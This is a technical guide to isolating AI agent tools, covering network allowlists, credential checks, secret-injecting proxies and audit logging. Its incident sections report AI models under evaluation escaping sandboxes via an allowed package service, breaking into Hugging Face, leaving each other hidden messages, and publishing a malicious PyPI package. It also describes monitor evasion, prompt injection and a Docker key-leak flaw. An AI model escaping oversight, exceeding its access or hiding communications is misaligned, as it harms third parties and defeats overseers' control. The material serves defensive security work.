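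The security company BeyondTrust found this weakness in AWS Bedrock AgentCore, an Amazon service that runs code for agents, and reported it to Amazon in September 2025. According to VPN Central's *AWS Bedrock AgentCore sandbox bypass allows covert DNS C2 and data exfiltration*, the researchers also used lookups to control the sandbox from outside. They could read stored files with the permissions the service had given the code interpreter. Amazon now recommends a different network mode to customers who want full control over traffic.

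The proxy design avoids the problem because the script never has to look up a name. The jail has no name server, and the proxy looks up only the names on its allowlist. Vercel's *A sandbox without a network boundary is only half a sandbox* describes a similar approach that applies one domain policy to both lookups and connections. A gap remains if the allowlist includes a host that answers lookups inside encrypted web requests, as some large content networks do. Keeping those hosts off the list closes the gap.

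### The reach of an allowed service

These controls apply only to the sandbox's own connections. The service it connects to can make further connections that don't pass through the proxy. For example, reports.example might add a logo to a report by fetching it from any address the user supplies. A script could supply an address that contains customer names, and the service would send those names to a server that the proxy would have blocked. A security flaw could have the same effect in a service without this feature.

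GitLab's *A sandbox is only as closed as what an AI agent can* (2026) draws the general conclusion that an allowlist extends a sandbox's reach to whatever its allowed services can contact, if code in the sandbox can take those services over. Let A be the set of allowed services and R(s) everything that service s can contact. In the worst case the sandbox can reach

```
A ∪ R(s₁) ∪ R(s₂) ∪ ...      for every service s₁, s₂, ... in A
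```

and further still if those destinations lead to others. A single entry can therefore open the whole internet. Smalley (2026), in *Sandbox vulnerability gives rogue AI agents a path to escape*, reports a flaw in Vercel Sandbox, which the start-up AIR disclosed in October 2026, that could make an approved server pass data to an unapproved one while handling a certificate.

### OpenAI's package service

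In July 2026, OpenAI models under evaluation reached the internet through an allowed service and broke into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI was running ExploitGym, which tests whether models can exploit software flaws, without the safeguards it uses for customers. According to OpenAI (2026), the test environment had no direct internet access but could contact an internal service that fetched software packages from public registries and stored them. The agents used previously unknown flaws in that service to reach other destinations.

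OpenAI's technical report describes an agent that gained full control of the virtual machine containing its sandbox on 9 July and tried to connect directly to the internet. OpenAI's outbound network controls blocked the connection. The agent then got out through the package service, because the block on direct traffic did not cover the service's own traffic.

The agents were looking for solutions to their test tasks and inferred that Hugging Face might have them. They used login credentials that other people had accidentally exposed online, and flaws in Hugging Face's systems, to run code on 41 of the production workers that process datasets. They also downloaded four private code repositories. Hugging Face detected the intrusion itself and disclosed it on 16 July, before it knew whose agents were responsible. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reported unauthorised access to some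 internal datasets and several credentials, but found no evidence of tampering with public models or datasets.

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) dates the first unintended internet access through the package service to 26 May. An internal team noticed such access at about that time, but the leaders who handled a security incident in early July did not understand its significance. OpenAI then rebuilt the service and blocked the routes it knew about, but the service could still contact the internet, and on 8 July the agents found another route. OpenAI did not detect the renewed activity until 19 July.

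The package service also linked sandboxes that should have been separate. Agents could write to it as well as download from it, and they left messages there for one another. At first they could do this without exploiting a flaw, because OpenAI had given many sandboxes the same credential for the service.

Most of these details come from OpenAI, although the security firm CrowdStrike helped validate the main findings. The models were unusually capable and were working on hacking tasks, so the incident is a poor guide to how often an ordinary coding agent would attack a package service. A human attacker or a malicious package could have used the weakness in the network design just as well.

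### Anthropic's misconfigured tests

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search its own cybersecurity tests for similar events. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (Anthropic, 30 July 2026) reported three incidents, among 141,006 runs, in which a Claude model reached the internet and broke into a real organisation's systems. In September, Anthropic disclosed a fourth incident, from January, which the first search had missed. A wider search of about 481 million transcripts found no others of similar severity.

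All four incidents happened in tests built by the same outside partner. According to the prompts, the models were in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open, so the models could reach the internet without exploiting an allowed service. One model published a malicious package on PyPI, the public registry for Python software, and 15 real systems installed and ran it in the hour or so before PyPI removed it.

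Anthropic at first considered the incidents closer to operational failures than to failures of the models, which seemed to believe that their targets were simulated. After further study, it concluded that the models had discounted considerable evidence that the targets were real and had acted recklessly. Anthropic believes that none of the incidents would have happened if the tests had been isolated as intended. Telling a model that it has no internet access doesn't block that access, and in these tests it made real systems easier to mistake for part of the exercise.

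### Restricting and testing the boundary

The surest way to eliminate the risk from an allowed service is to remove it, as OpenAI did with the package service in its research sandboxes. If a tool needs such a service, the developer should patch it as promptly as a public-facing server. GitLab also recommends blocking the administrative functions that a sandbox never needs and letting the service connect only to the registries it uses. Making the service read-only for sandboxes would also prevent them from using it to leave each other messages.

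The sandbox's proxy also needs restricted network access, because untrusted code can contact it. A firewall outside the jail should limit the proxy to the addresses that reports.example uses. A flaw in the proxy would then expose much less than the whole internet, even if those addresses belong to a content network. OpenAI now requires two independent layers of network isolation for high-risk code, one at the sandbox and one in the surrounding cluster. It is also adding controls to stop sandboxed code and compromised services from changing their own network limits.

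Configurations also go wrong, so the supervisor should test the boundary from inside the jail. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) asks outside testers to verify the isolation before every evaluation. For run_python, a trusted test program could make these attempts before each run, over both IPv4 and IPv6:

| Attempt from inside the jail | Expected result |
|---|---|
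| Send a test message to reports.example through the proxy | Succeeds |
| Contact another host through the proxy | The proxy refuses |
| Connect directly to a public address | Fails |
| Look up a public name without the proxy | Fails |
| Contact 169.254.169.254, directly and through the proxy | Fails |

The permitted message is necessary because all the other attempts would fail as expected even if the network cable were broken. If any result is wrong, the supervisor should not start the script.

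These tests would probably have exposed Anthropic's misconfiguration, since the machines had an open connection. They would have missed OpenAI's problem, because direct connections from its sandboxes did fail. Finding flaws in an allowed service requires someone to attack it. OpenAI is developing tools that use its own models to do this regularly. Anthropic asks its partners to have the model under test try to escape, under close supervision, before an evaluation begins.

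Monitoring can catch some of what testing misses. A normal `run_python` call makes one request to one host, so a request to a refused destination, a direct connection attempt or an unusually large upload should raise an alert. Traffic to a package service is nearly as predictable. GitLab suggests alerts for connections that stay open, large outbound transfers, repeated requests for packages that don't exist, and any use of admin functions.

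Responders also have to act on alerts. On 27 June, almost two weeks before the agents reached Hugging Face, a monitoring tool flagged suspicious activity in OpenAI's research environment. OpenAI's responders traced it to an ExploitGym evaluation that was using the package service as a route into the network, but the on-call staff advised that the evaluation didn't need to stop. For its most severe alerts, OpenAI now expects responders to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false.

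## Checking and supplying credentials before a tool runs

To deliver the sales totals to reports.example, the tool needs a credential as well as network access, usually an API key or a token. Most credentials work for whoever holds them, including a script that follows an attacker's instructions. Gore (2026) notes in *Distributing Security Controls Through Harness Engineering* that coding agents commonly inherit the permissive credentials of the user who runs them. The supervisor therefore has to decide whether a call should have a credential and, if so, supply one without giving the tool more than it needs.

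### Three separate checks

"Validating credentials" can mean any of three checks:

- Authentication establishes who is asking. For the sales tool, the harness confirms that the request comes from an analyst's current login session.
- Authorization establishes whether this analyst may make this call for this task.
- The credential check establishes whether the token for reports.example exists, will last long enough and has the right scope, meaning the set of actions for which the service accepts it.

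A request can pass one check and fail another. An analyst with a valid login may not be allowed to send company figures outside the company, and an analyst who is allowed to may have a token that expired overnight. A harness that checks only the credential is the most dangerous, because anyone who can reach it can use the company's token.

The user's identity has to come from the login session, not the tool call. The model generates the call's arguments, so an instruction planted in data.csv could cause them to specify a different user. The process identity that nsjail assigns can't reliably identify the user either, since every analyst's script may run under the same Linux account.

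Authorization depends on the task as well as the user. The analyst may have the right to delete old reports, but a request for totals by region gives the agent no reason to delete anything.

### The order of the checks

For run_python, the supervisor could make the checks like this:

```
function run_python(call, session):
    user = authenticate(session)
    if user is unknown:
        return refuse("The user must sign in again.")

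    if not permitted(user, session.task, call):
        return refuse("This task does not allow this call.")

    token = find_token(user, "reports.example")
    if token exists but expires before now + 30 s + 60 s:
        token = renew(token)
    if token is missing, revoked or still too short-lived,
            or lacks the scope "totals:write":
        return refuse("No usable credential. Do not look for another.")

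    totals = run_in_jail(call.arguments)    # the jail gets no token
    return send(totals, token)              # outside the jail

if any check cannot finish: refuse
```

The 30 seconds are the script's time limit, and the other 60 leave time to send the totals. Authorization comes second because it depends on the user's identity. The credential check comes last so that the supervisor doesn't touch a secret for a call it will refuse. This order also prevents an unauthorized caller from learning, through error messages, which credentials exist.

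The right response depends on which check fails. Only the user can fix a failed login. If a call fails the policy check, the supervisor can return an error or, for borderline cases, ask a person. The supervisor can also renew an expired token without involving the model, but a missing scope requires someone with the authority to grant it.

If the last refusal is poorly worded, an agent may search for another token, as Anthropic's overeager agent did. *Intent-Governed Tool Authorization for AI Agents* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) assigns each kind of refusal a fixed code. A harness can use these codes to prompt the user for clarification when a request is ambiguous, and to avoid retrying a call that exceeded its limits.

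The final line makes the procedure fail closed, meaning the supervisor blocks the call if the policy server doesn't respond. Running the call anyway would let anyone who can overload the server disable the check. However, failing closed also means that an outage stops every tool that depends on the server, so a busy system may need a second one.

GitLab's agent platform makes the opposite choice. It normally runs agent jobs in a sandbox, but if a job lacks the privileges to create the necessary namespaces, the job runs without one and logs a warning. GitLab acknowledges that such a job can appear to work normally while unprotected. Since version 19.6, administrators can choose to make the job fail instead. Even with that setting, the platform decides whether the sandbox is available by looking for the sandbox program inside the job. A project with its own container image supplies that program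 itself, so GitLab can't guarantee isolation there. A supervisor should rely only on evidence that the tool and its project can't alter.

### A 15-minute token and a 20-minute job

A check before launch shows only whether a credential is valid at that moment. If a sales file grows so large that the script processing it needs 20 minutes, but the service's tokens last 15, the token will expire before the script finishes.

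| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 12:00 | The supervisor obtains a token, confirms that it is valid and starts the job |
| 12:15 | The token expires while the script is still calculating |
| 12:20 | The script finishes, and the service rejects the totals |

The supervisor's check at 12:00 was correct but didn't cover the whole run. Under the pseudocode's stricter rule, the supervisor would compare the token's expiry time, 12:15, with 12:21, the end of the job plus a minute for sending. It wouldn't start the job, because renewing the token would only produce another 15-minute one. This would avoid a wasted run but wouldn't deliver the totals.

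The developer could ask the service for 25-minute tokens, but a thief would then have up to 25 minutes to use a stolen one. Alternatively, the supervisor could renew the token during the run, for example at 12:12, which would extend access until 12:27. This is awkward if the script holds the token, because the supervisor then has to deliver the new one into a running jail.

For the sales tool, it is best to obtain the token at 12:20, after the script has finished. Only the trusted sending code needs the token, which can expire a minute later. The supervisor should still confirm at 12:00 that the analyst is entitled to one, since this catches most problems before the long calculation. The issuer could still refuse at 12:20, so the supervisor should save the totals and allow another attempt. If each attempt carries the same call identifier, the service can discard duplicates.

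Access can also be revoked after the check. If an administrator withdraws the analyst's access at 12:05, a service that checks every token with the issuer will reject the analyst's token from then on. But some services check only a token's signature and expiry time, and they would accept this token until it expires at 12:15. A shorter token lifetime reduces that delay.

Neither expiry nor revocation prevents misuse of a valid token. A token with the scope totals:write lets its holder submit false totals or the right ones a thousand times. The service can check that the token is current and has the correct scope, but it has no record of what the analyst asked the agent to do.

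### Checking a call against the user's request

Zhu and Wang try to supply that missing record. Before an agent acts, their gateway turns the user's request into an "intent certificate", a short-lived record of what the request justifies. Only the authenticated user's own message can justify anything. Attachments, web pages and tool outputs may influence the agent's plan, but they don't count as part of the request.

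For the sales task, a certificate might contain:

```
allowed actions    read, summarize, export
denied actions     update, delete, administer
resources          /work/data.csv
largest effect     one table of regional totals to reports.example
expires            after 10 minutes, or once the totals are sent
```

If a cell in data.csv contained an instruction for the model to delete last year's reports, the analyst's credential might permit the deletion, but the certificate wouldn't. The gateway also hides tools that the certificate doesn't cover, so the model normally doesn't see the delete tool.

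Zhu and Wang's basic requirement is that the policy for a session must never be more permissive than the fixed policy for the application. Let a be the application, t the tool, x its arguments, e the gateway's estimate of the call's effect, and C the certificate. In outline, a call is eligible only if

```
Allowed(a, t, x)  ∧  Valid(C)  ∧  Consistent(C, t, x, e)
```

- Allowed means that the fixed policy permits the call.
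- Valid means that the certificate matches this request, user, session and policy version, and that nobody has revoked it. The current time must also be before its expiry.
- Consistent means that the tool performs only allowed actions and no denied ones, and that its arguments and estimated effect stay within the certificate's limits.

All three conditions must hold, so even a badly written certificate can't authorize a call that the fixed policy forbids. But if the certificate is too broad for the request, the second and third conditions protect against very little. If the certificate is missing or expired, the system refuses the call or asks the user, and never decides based on the fixed policy alone.

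The gateway can also send an eligible call to a person for review. Zhu and Wang classify sending data out as high-risk, so the analyst would have to confirm delivery of the totals. The gateway doesn't immediately execute a call whose effect it can't bound in advance, which includes most model-written Python. The design fits the sending step much better than it fits Python, since a host name and a small table are easy to compare with a request.

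The main test put three open-weight models through 34 synthetic tasks, three times each, for 306 trials. In the 198 trials with an attack or an ambiguous request, the gateway accepted 40 unjustified actions as drafts for review and executed none. But it completed none of the 108 legitimate trials without review. Of these, 36 ended as drafts, and 67 failed because the model produced a malformed call. The absence of harmful executions is therefore weak evidence for the design, because a system that completes no legitimate tasks without review has little opportunity to do harm.

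The certificates seem to be the weakest part. When Zhu and Wang wrote correct certificates by hand, the gateway hid every unjustified high-risk tool and accepted no unjustified action in 176 scripted cases. In a separate test, models writing the certificates identified the kind of action in 73% to 85% of requests but the exact resources in only 18% to 58%. Stronger models would probably do better. Re-scoring the main test under stricter rules for certificates eliminated the 40 unjustified drafts but also reduced the share of legitimate trials with a usable result from 33% to 14%.

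### Ways to supply the secret

After a call passes the checks, the supervisor must get the credential to whatever will use it. The first three methods below put the secret in the jail. Any of them could deliver a short-lived token, which is a safer kind of secret. A proxy keeps the secret outside the jail.

| Method | What hostile code in the jail can read | What it can do |
|---|---|---|
| Environment variable | The secret | Use or leak it, and pass it to every program it starts |
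| File | The secret, for as long as the file is visible | Use or leak it |
| File descriptor that leads to the secret | The secret, unless trusted code has already emptied and closed it | Use or leak it |
| Short-lived scoped token | The token | Use or leak it, but only within its scope and until it expires |
| Proxy outside the sandbox | A placeholder | Make any request that the proxy will authenticate |

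The first four are still unsafe with the network cut off, because a script can print a secret to standard output. Unless the harness removes the secret, it goes to the model and into the record of the run.

Environment variables are convenient because most programs already look for their keys there. By default, nsjail clears the environment, which keeps inherited keys out, but the option `keep_env: true` copies the harness's whole environment into the jail. On a developer's machine, that may include AWS, GitHub and Anthropic keys from a shell start-up file. Apache Magpie points out that such keys can leak even if the agent itself never reads them, because any program it starts inherits them. If a tool needs one variable, the nsjail configuration can supply just that variable by name.

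Keeping the environment also restores variables that change how programs behave. @IT's *人が「承認」した無害なコマンドでAIが乗っ取られる コードエディタCursorを襲った“2行の攻撃*, a Japanese report on a Docker article, describes a flaw of this kind in the code editor Cursor. An attacker could plant text that made the agent change an environment variable without asking the user. If the user then approved a harmless command, that command would read the variable and run the attacker's program. Cursor fixed the flaw in version 2.3.

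Deleting the variable that holds a token offers little protection against untrusted code that later runs in the same process. *Zapocalypse*, Token Security's account of an attack on the automation service Zapier, explains that Python's delete operation removes the variable's name but doesn't overwrite the bytes that held its value. The untrusted code may be able to recover those bytes. A trusted wrapper that runs the model's script in its own Python process should therefore never hold the token.

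nsjail's mounts control which programs can see a file, so a secret stored in a file can at least be hidden from the other programs. The common mistake is to keep secrets among the project's files. Docker's *Coding Agent Horror Stories* describes how an agent opens a project's .env file to find a key's name, which puts the key itself in the model's context. The model may then copy the key into a test or a configuration file. According to the same article, the security company GitGuardian found about 28.65 million new secrets in public GitHub code from 2025, and AI-assisted code leaked secrets at roughly twice the usual rate. Docker sells a product meant to prevent such leaks, and people who code with AI may be more or less careful with keys than others, so the comparison doesn't prove that the agents caused the difference.

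Permissions inside a sandbox are a poor way to protect secrets kept there. In April 2026, the sandbox provider Daytona (2026) told customers to replace API keys they had used with sandboxes where code could gain root privileges through sudo. Customers whose sandboxes offered neither root nor sudo weren't exposed.

A file descriptor is a number that refers to an open file or connection. nsjail closes most of them before the tool starts, but its pass_fd option can keep one open. If that descriptor leads to the secret itself, hostile code can read the secret. A better use of the option is to pass a connection to a trusted program that keeps the key and performs limited operations with it. Docker Sandboxes, which runs coding agents in microVMs, does this with SSH keys. According to @IT, code in the sandbox can have the host's key-holding program authenticate for it but can't copy the key. The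 code can use the key this way only while the sandbox runs, and the network policy limits which servers it can contact.

### Lifetime and scope

A thief can use a leaked token well before it expires, even if it lasts only 15 minutes. Help Net Security's *Bots exploited leaked AWS key from Docker image in under 8 seconds* (2026) reports an experiment by Tsouvalas and Nikiforakis of Stony Brook University. They published 300 copies of a common software image, each containing decoy keys for AWS, OpenAI and Anthropic. In the first round of 100 images, the median time to first use of an AWS key was 51 seconds. Bots had used 93% of the keys within five minutes and all of them within 15.

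Most bots first queried AWS to identify the key's owner, and about half of the network addresses did nothing else. The more expensive abuse often came later. One OpenAI key went unused for weeks. Then, about a month after the last image was published, someone made 143 requests with it in under 24 hours and used up the account's balance. The researchers suspect that thieves test keys and then resell them. Keys that expired after 15 minutes would have prevented this later use, but not the first tests.

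Limiting what a key could do made a clearer difference. In the second round, some of the OpenAI and Anthropic keys had restricted permissions, and nobody used those keys for paid model output. The bots were searching public images for keys worth money, so an attacker who wants one company's sales figures might behave differently. But an attacker can't use a token that only allows submitting totals to read earlier reports, no matter how quickly they steal it.

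### Keeping the secret outside

A proxy outside the sandbox can add the real credential to a request as it leaves. In Docker Sandboxes, the agent sends a placeholder and a proxy on the host replaces it with the key, according to Docker's *Credentials*. LangChain's *Sandbox auth proxy* describes a similar feature. The proxy can renew a token during a long run without involving the script, which would also solve the 20-minute job's problem.

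Hostile code can't steal the key, but it can still send requests that the proxy authenticates with the key. If the key permits deleting reports and the proxy authenticates every request to reports.example, the script can delete reports. The proxy should therefore add the key only to requests that the task needs, such as one that submits totals. The service must also not repeat the key in its replies. Some testing services return every header they receive, so a script could read the key in the reply.

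The sales tool is more restricted, because its script can't make any authenticated requests. A tool that queries a service repeatedly while running would need the proxy instead.

Cloudera, a data-platform company, redesigned its Agent Studio to keep credentials away from tools. Agent Studio originally ran all tools, including those written by users, in one shared runtime. Cloudera's *Secure Tool Execution and Development* explains that this runtime could access host directories, temporary files and inherited environment variables, so a tool could expose credentials unrelated to its work. Agent Studio now runs each tool in isolation with cleaned environment variables. The tool can read only designated project directories and, during a workflow, write only to its own output directory. Cloudera doesn't report any tests of the new design, but the change removes the most direct way for a tool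 to get another tool's secrets.

### The Docker Sandboxes flaw

A proxy protects a key only if it sends the key to the right place. On 30 November 2026, Docker fixed a flaw that made its proxy send keys to destinations the user had never approved. Peyton Kennedy found the flaw and described it in Endor Labs' *CVE-2026-136998*. The agent didn't need to escape from its virtual machine, because the trusted proxy outside it sent the keys.

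The flaw involved agent kits, packaged agent configurations that anyone can publish. A kit specifies which requests should carry a key, and the user stores the key on the host. Docker treats supplying a key and approving its use as separate steps. When a user approves a third-party kit's request, Docker Sandboxes creates a "binding" that records the service and the approved domains. Docker introduced this system in version 0.43.0, in September 2026.

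The Hacker News' *Docker Sandboxes Flaw Lets Malicious AI Agent Kit Updates Steal Developers' API* (2026) reports that the software never read the recorded domains back. When a request left the sandbox, the proxy checked only whether a binding existed for the service. In outline, the faulty check and its replacement were:

```
0.43.0 up to, but not including, 0.55.0
    if the user has approved this service:
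        add the key for any host that the current kit names

0.55.0
    if the user has approved this host for this type of credential:
        add the key
```

Kennedy tested this with a dummy Anthropic key. He approved a kit that listed api.anthropic.com as its only destination, then replaced it with a version that named his own test server. When he created the next sandbox, no prompt appeared, and the proxy sent the dummy key to the test server unencrypted. The approval persisted after he deleted the original sandbox. A new version of a kit could also add its server to the network allowlist without a prompt, so the allowlist didn't stop the transfer.

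Docker's advisory, which Intruder's *CVE-2026-136998* (2026) reproduces, gives the same cause: the software recorded approved destinations but didn't enforce them. According to the advisory, an attack requires the user to have approved the service earlier and then to launch the modified kit. On the same 10-point scale, Docker rates the flaw 5.6 and Kennedy rates it 6.9. They disagree about whether the score should include harm to the account that the stolen key opens. By early December, nobody had reported an attack that used the flaw.

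Thirteen built-in services, including Anthropic, OpenAI, GitHub and Google, shared the faulty code, although Kennedy tested only Anthropic. Docker's *Authenticate command-line tools* explains that stored keys are available to all future sandboxes by default, so one malicious kit could obtain a key the user relied on everywhere. Users can limit a key to a single sandbox instead.

The fix makes the proxy enforce the approved destinations, with separate lists for API keys and for OAuth, a sign-in system that issues tokens. According to *请升级：Docker 沙箱曝泄密漏洞，影响 OpenAI、GitHub 等 AI 服务*, a report from the Chinese technology site IT之家, version 0.55.0 also treats a binding with no approved destinations as missing, so an incomplete record fails closed. Docker had made a similar change four weeks earlier, in version 0.51.0, when it stopped adding custom secrets that had no listed destination.

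Upgrading doesn't make a leaked key safe again. PCQuest advises users to review their third-party kits, replace any key that may have leaked, and look for unexplained activity in billing records and code repositories.

Developers of other proxies can test for the same fault as Kennedy did, by approving one destination for a dummy key, changing the configuration to name their own server, and checking whether the key arrives there. A proxy could also tie each approval to the exact version of a kit, so that any update requires a new approval. This would catch other harmful changes too, but it would add prompts that users may approve without reading.

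Users can't rely on Docker's policy log to tell whether a key leaked. It recorded that the connection to Kennedy's server was allowed, but not that the proxy had added a key to the request. A proxy should log the name, but not the value, of each credential it adds, along with the destination and the tool call that caused the request.

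## Recording everything that goes in and out

I/O capture means recording everything that goes into and comes out of a tool call. Before the first call runs, the supervisor needs a list of what to record, to avoid gaps like the missing key in Docker's policy log.

### What a full record contains

*Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao, 2026) examines a draft internet standard for authorizing agents. The standard's seven minimum audit fields include the action an agent requested, but not the arguments that determine the action's effect, such as the recipient of an email. A log of `run_python` calls with only these fields would show that the tool ran but almost nothing about what it did, because the program itself is an argument.

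A useful test is whether another person could rerun the call from the record alone and explain any difference in the result. This record of the sales call would pass:

```
{"seq": 418, "call_id": "c1", "task": "t-207", "user": "analyst-12",
 "tool": "run_python",
 "arguments": {"code": "sha256:5c1e...", "input": "/work/data.csv"},
 "decision": {"result": "allow", "policy": "tools-v14"},
 "sandbox": {"nsjail": "3.6", "config": "sha256:90ab...",
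             "seccomp_policy": "sha256:e27d...",
             "python_and_libraries": "sha256:3b66..."},
 "input_files": [{"path": "/work/data.csv", "bytes": 48210,
                  "content": "sha256:77f0..."}],
 "stdin": {"bytes": 612, "content": "sha256:5c1e..."},
 "started": "2026-12-04T12:00:00.104Z",

 "ended": "2026-12-04T12:00:00.391Z",
 "stdout": {"bytes": 21, "content": "sha256:b81e...", "complete": true},
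 "stderr": {"bytes": 0, "complete": true},
 "exit": {"status": 0, "signal": null, "timed_out": false},
 "files_changed": [{"path": "/work/totals.csv", "change": "created",
                    "bytes": 21, "content": "sha256:b81e..."}],
 "network": [{"sent_by": "supervisor", "method": "POST",
              "host": "reports.example", "path": "/v1/sales-totals",
              "credential": "reports-token", "bytes": 26,
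              "content": "sha256:c94d...", "response": 201}],
 "returned_to_model": {"text": "North,1200\nSouth,950\nDelivered.",
                       "shortened": false},
 "lost_events": 0,
 "previous_hash": "6d0f...", "hash": "a352..."}
```

Each `sha256` value, shortened here, is a fingerprint of content that the supervisor stores separately, so a hundred calls that read the same data.csv need only one stored copy. Recording only the path would not be enough, because someone may replace the file later.

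The `code` and `stdin` entries have the same fingerprint because the supervisor pipes the model's code into Python. If they differed, something would have changed the program between the check and the launch. The policy entries matter because one version of the policy may allow a call that the next forbids. The supervisor should also keep nsjail's log of the run, which lists the mounts nsjail set up.

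To find changed files, the supervisor compares fingerprints of everything in /work before and after the run. This misses intermediate versions, such as the first version of a file that the script writes twice.

The supervisor should save the first half of the record before it starts the script. If the machine crashes during the run, that half still shows what was running. If the supervisor can't save it, perhaps because the disk is full, it should not start the script. Sigdel and Baral also split their log, writing one line for each call and another for each policy decision. Both lines have the same task and step numbers, so a program can join them later.

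A system with several agents needs more fields. *Agent Flight Recorder* (Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner, 2026) proposes a format that includes who approved an action and which other agent requested it. The format omits the model's reasoning, partly because providers may forbid customers to log it. Named fields also make a log easier to search. In one synthetic test, a text search for policy decisions returned 79 matches, only one of them relevant, while a query on the right field returned just that one.

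### Pipes and terminals

The supervisor can receive a script's output through pipes or through a terminal. A pipe is a one-way channel with a small buffer in the kernel. Every arrangement loses something:

| Arrangement | What it preserves | What it loses |
|---|---|---|
| One pipe for output, another for errors | Exact bytes, and which stream they came from | The exact order between the streams |
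| One pipe for both | Exact bytes, in the order the script wrote them | Which stream they came from |
| A terminal | The order, and the behavior of interactive programs | Which stream they came from, and some exact bytes |

Separate pipes for standard output and standard error suit `run_python` best, because the supervisor has to send the totals without any error text mixed in. The supervisor can record when it receives each piece of output, but if both pipes receive data between reads, it can't determine which came first.

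Python makes the ordering worse. When standard output goes to a pipe, Python buffers the text and sends it in blocks, but it sends error text promptly. A warning about March may therefore arrive before the line "Reading March". If the kernel kills the script, any text still in the buffer is lost. Starting Python with `-u` turns this buffering off. The usual alternative, the `PYTHONUNBUFFERED` environment variable, wouldn't work here because the `-I` flag in the sales configuration makes Python ignore it.

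A pseudo-terminal is software that imitates a text terminal. It normally repeats its input in its output and adds a carriage return to each line ending. Many programs also add colors and progress bars when they detect a terminal. In the usual line-by-line mode, Linux cuts off input lines at 4,096 characters, which could damage model-written code. A pseudo-terminal is still the right choice for programs that don't work without a terminal, such as an installer that asks questions.

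How a command receives its input can also affect whether policies are enforced. agentsh applies policies to agents' commands, partly by replacing the system's shell with a wrapper. According to its *Setup & Integration*, if a command's input comes through a pipe, the wrapper skips its policy checks and starts the real shell directly to keep binary data intact. Many harnesses run commands this way, so developers who rely on the wrapper should turn on the setting that forces the checks.

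### Two ways to lose output

A harness that waits for a tool to exit before reading its output can wait forever. Suppose the sales script prints 100,000 bytes of detail and then the totals:

1. The script writes 65,536 bytes, which fills the pipe. This is 64 KiB, the usual Linux default.
2. The script tries to write more, and the kernel puts it to sleep until someone reads from the pipe.
3. The harness is waiting for the script to exit, so nobody reads.
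4. After 30 seconds, nsjail kills the script.
5. The harness reads the 65,536 bytes and reports a timeout.

The last 34,464 bytes of detail and the totals are lost. The script also looks slow, so a developer might raise the time limit, which would only prolong the wait. Tests with short outputs would not reveal the fault.

The supervisor should read both pipes at the same time while the script runs, because the error pipe can fill up if it reads all the output first. It should write the data to disk as it arrives, since a script that prints endlessly could otherwise exhaust the supervisor's memory. When the recorded data reaches a set limit, such as 50 MB, the supervisor should stop the script and set `complete` to false.

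Some harnesses avoid pipes by sending output to a file, but then the kernel's limit on file size applies. The limit applies to the process that writes, even if the supervisor opened the file outside the jail. With nsjail's default of 1 MB, if a script prints 3 MB, only the first 1,048,576 bytes are saved. Python then raises "File too large", but if error text goes to the same file, that message can't be written either.

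The sales configuration raises this limit to 64 MB, but pipes avoid the problem because the jail's limits apply neither to them nor to the supervisor, which writes the file. Two options in the NsJail help text are also best avoided, because `--silent` discards all of a program's output and `--stderr_to_null` discards its error text.

### Output shortened for the model

A model can read only a limited amount of text at once, so harnesses often shorten long outputs. The supervisor should store both the full output and the shortened text. Suppose a script prints 5,000 lines and the harness returns only the first and last 100. Line 2,310 is a warning that the script skipped 900 rows because it couldn't read their dates. The totals at the end look normal, so the model reports them as complete.

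An investigator could tell from the full output that the totals were wrong, and from the shortened text that the model never received the warning. An investigator who had only the full output might blame the model for ignoring the warning, and nobody would know the warning existed if only the shortened text had been kept.

Long commands cause a similar problem. agentsh can log every program launch by pausing execve through seccomp notification and reading the program's arguments. It reads at most 1,000 arguments or 65,536 bytes and, by default, refuses to start a program whose arguments exceed either limit. This default is sensible because a script could otherwise hide the important part of a command past the point where the log stops.

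### What each layer sees

The supervisor's record shows what entered and left the jail, but not each step in between. Other layers of monitoring can fill some of these gaps:

| Layer | What it records | Cost | Main gaps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harness transcript | Prompts, tool calls and returned text | Very low | What a program does after it starts |
| Supervisor's record | Inputs, outputs, exit status and changed files | Storage and copying | Steps that leave no lasting trace |
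| seccomp log | Refused system calls, by number | Low if refusals are rare | Permitted calls, file paths and addresses |
| Linux audit | Selected system calls, with file paths and process identity | High if there are many events | File contents, and events lost under load |
| eBPF tracing | System calls, and data passing through selected library functions | About 0.2% to 8% in three studies | Access to mapped files, and unfamiliar encryption software |

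The transcript is the layer that takes the fewest resources to record, and most harnesses already keep it, but it can omit even what the model did. *Hearsay* (Dai, Yang and colleagues, 2026) compared the records of five harnesses with a separate log of their traffic. One of them, SWE-agent, accepts only one tool call per reply. When a model sent several, SWE-agent rejected the reply and recorded neither the reply nor the rejection. This or a similar omission affected 19 of SWE-agent's 28 runs with one model, although each record looked complete.

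Linux audit is the kernel's built-in system for logging security events. An administrator chooses which system calls it records. *Agent-Warden* (Cui, Gu and colleagues, 2026) describes the main sources of overhead in Linux audit as switching between the kernel and ordinary programs and copying each event out of the kernel. When events arrive faster than the logging program can handle them, some may be lost. The kernel counts the losses, and the supervisor can copy the count into `lost_events` so that readers can tell a gap in the log from a quiet period.

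Tracing with eBPF runs small programs inside the kernel whenever a chosen event occurs. On an encrypted connection, a system-call trace shows a message's destination and size, but the program has already encrypted the content before passing it to the kernel. *AgentSight* (Zheng, Yu and colleagues, 2025) uses eBPF to attach probes to the functions that send and receive data in OpenSSL, a common encryption library. The probes copy outgoing data before encryption and incoming data after decryption.

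AgentSight slowed Claude Code by 2.9% on average over three programming tasks, each run three times. Agents spend much of their time waiting for a model, so a tool that constantly makes system calls could slow down more. The probes also have to match the software. A program that includes its own encryption code, or scrambles data before passing it to OpenSSL, would leave nothing readable in the trace.

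AgentSight follows only the agent and the processes descended from it, and it links actions to a model's reply partly by checking whether they happen within 100 to 500 milliseconds of it. *AgentLoupe* (Bao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) shows how an attack can evade this tracking. An agent adds an entry to the system's schedule, and an hour later the scheduler, which isn't descended from the agent, runs a malicious script. AgentLoupe labels each file with the model interaction behind it and passes the label to any process that later opens the file. In two staged attacks, it traced the harm back to its origin.

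Recording inputs and outputs matters even for the sales tool, because a file left in /work may cause problems the next day. AgentLoupe slowed three tasks by 4.5% to 8.0%. It keeps at most about 128 KiB of each encrypted message it reads and marks longer ones as incomplete. Bao and colleagues have not measured how often AgentLoupe's labels are wrong.

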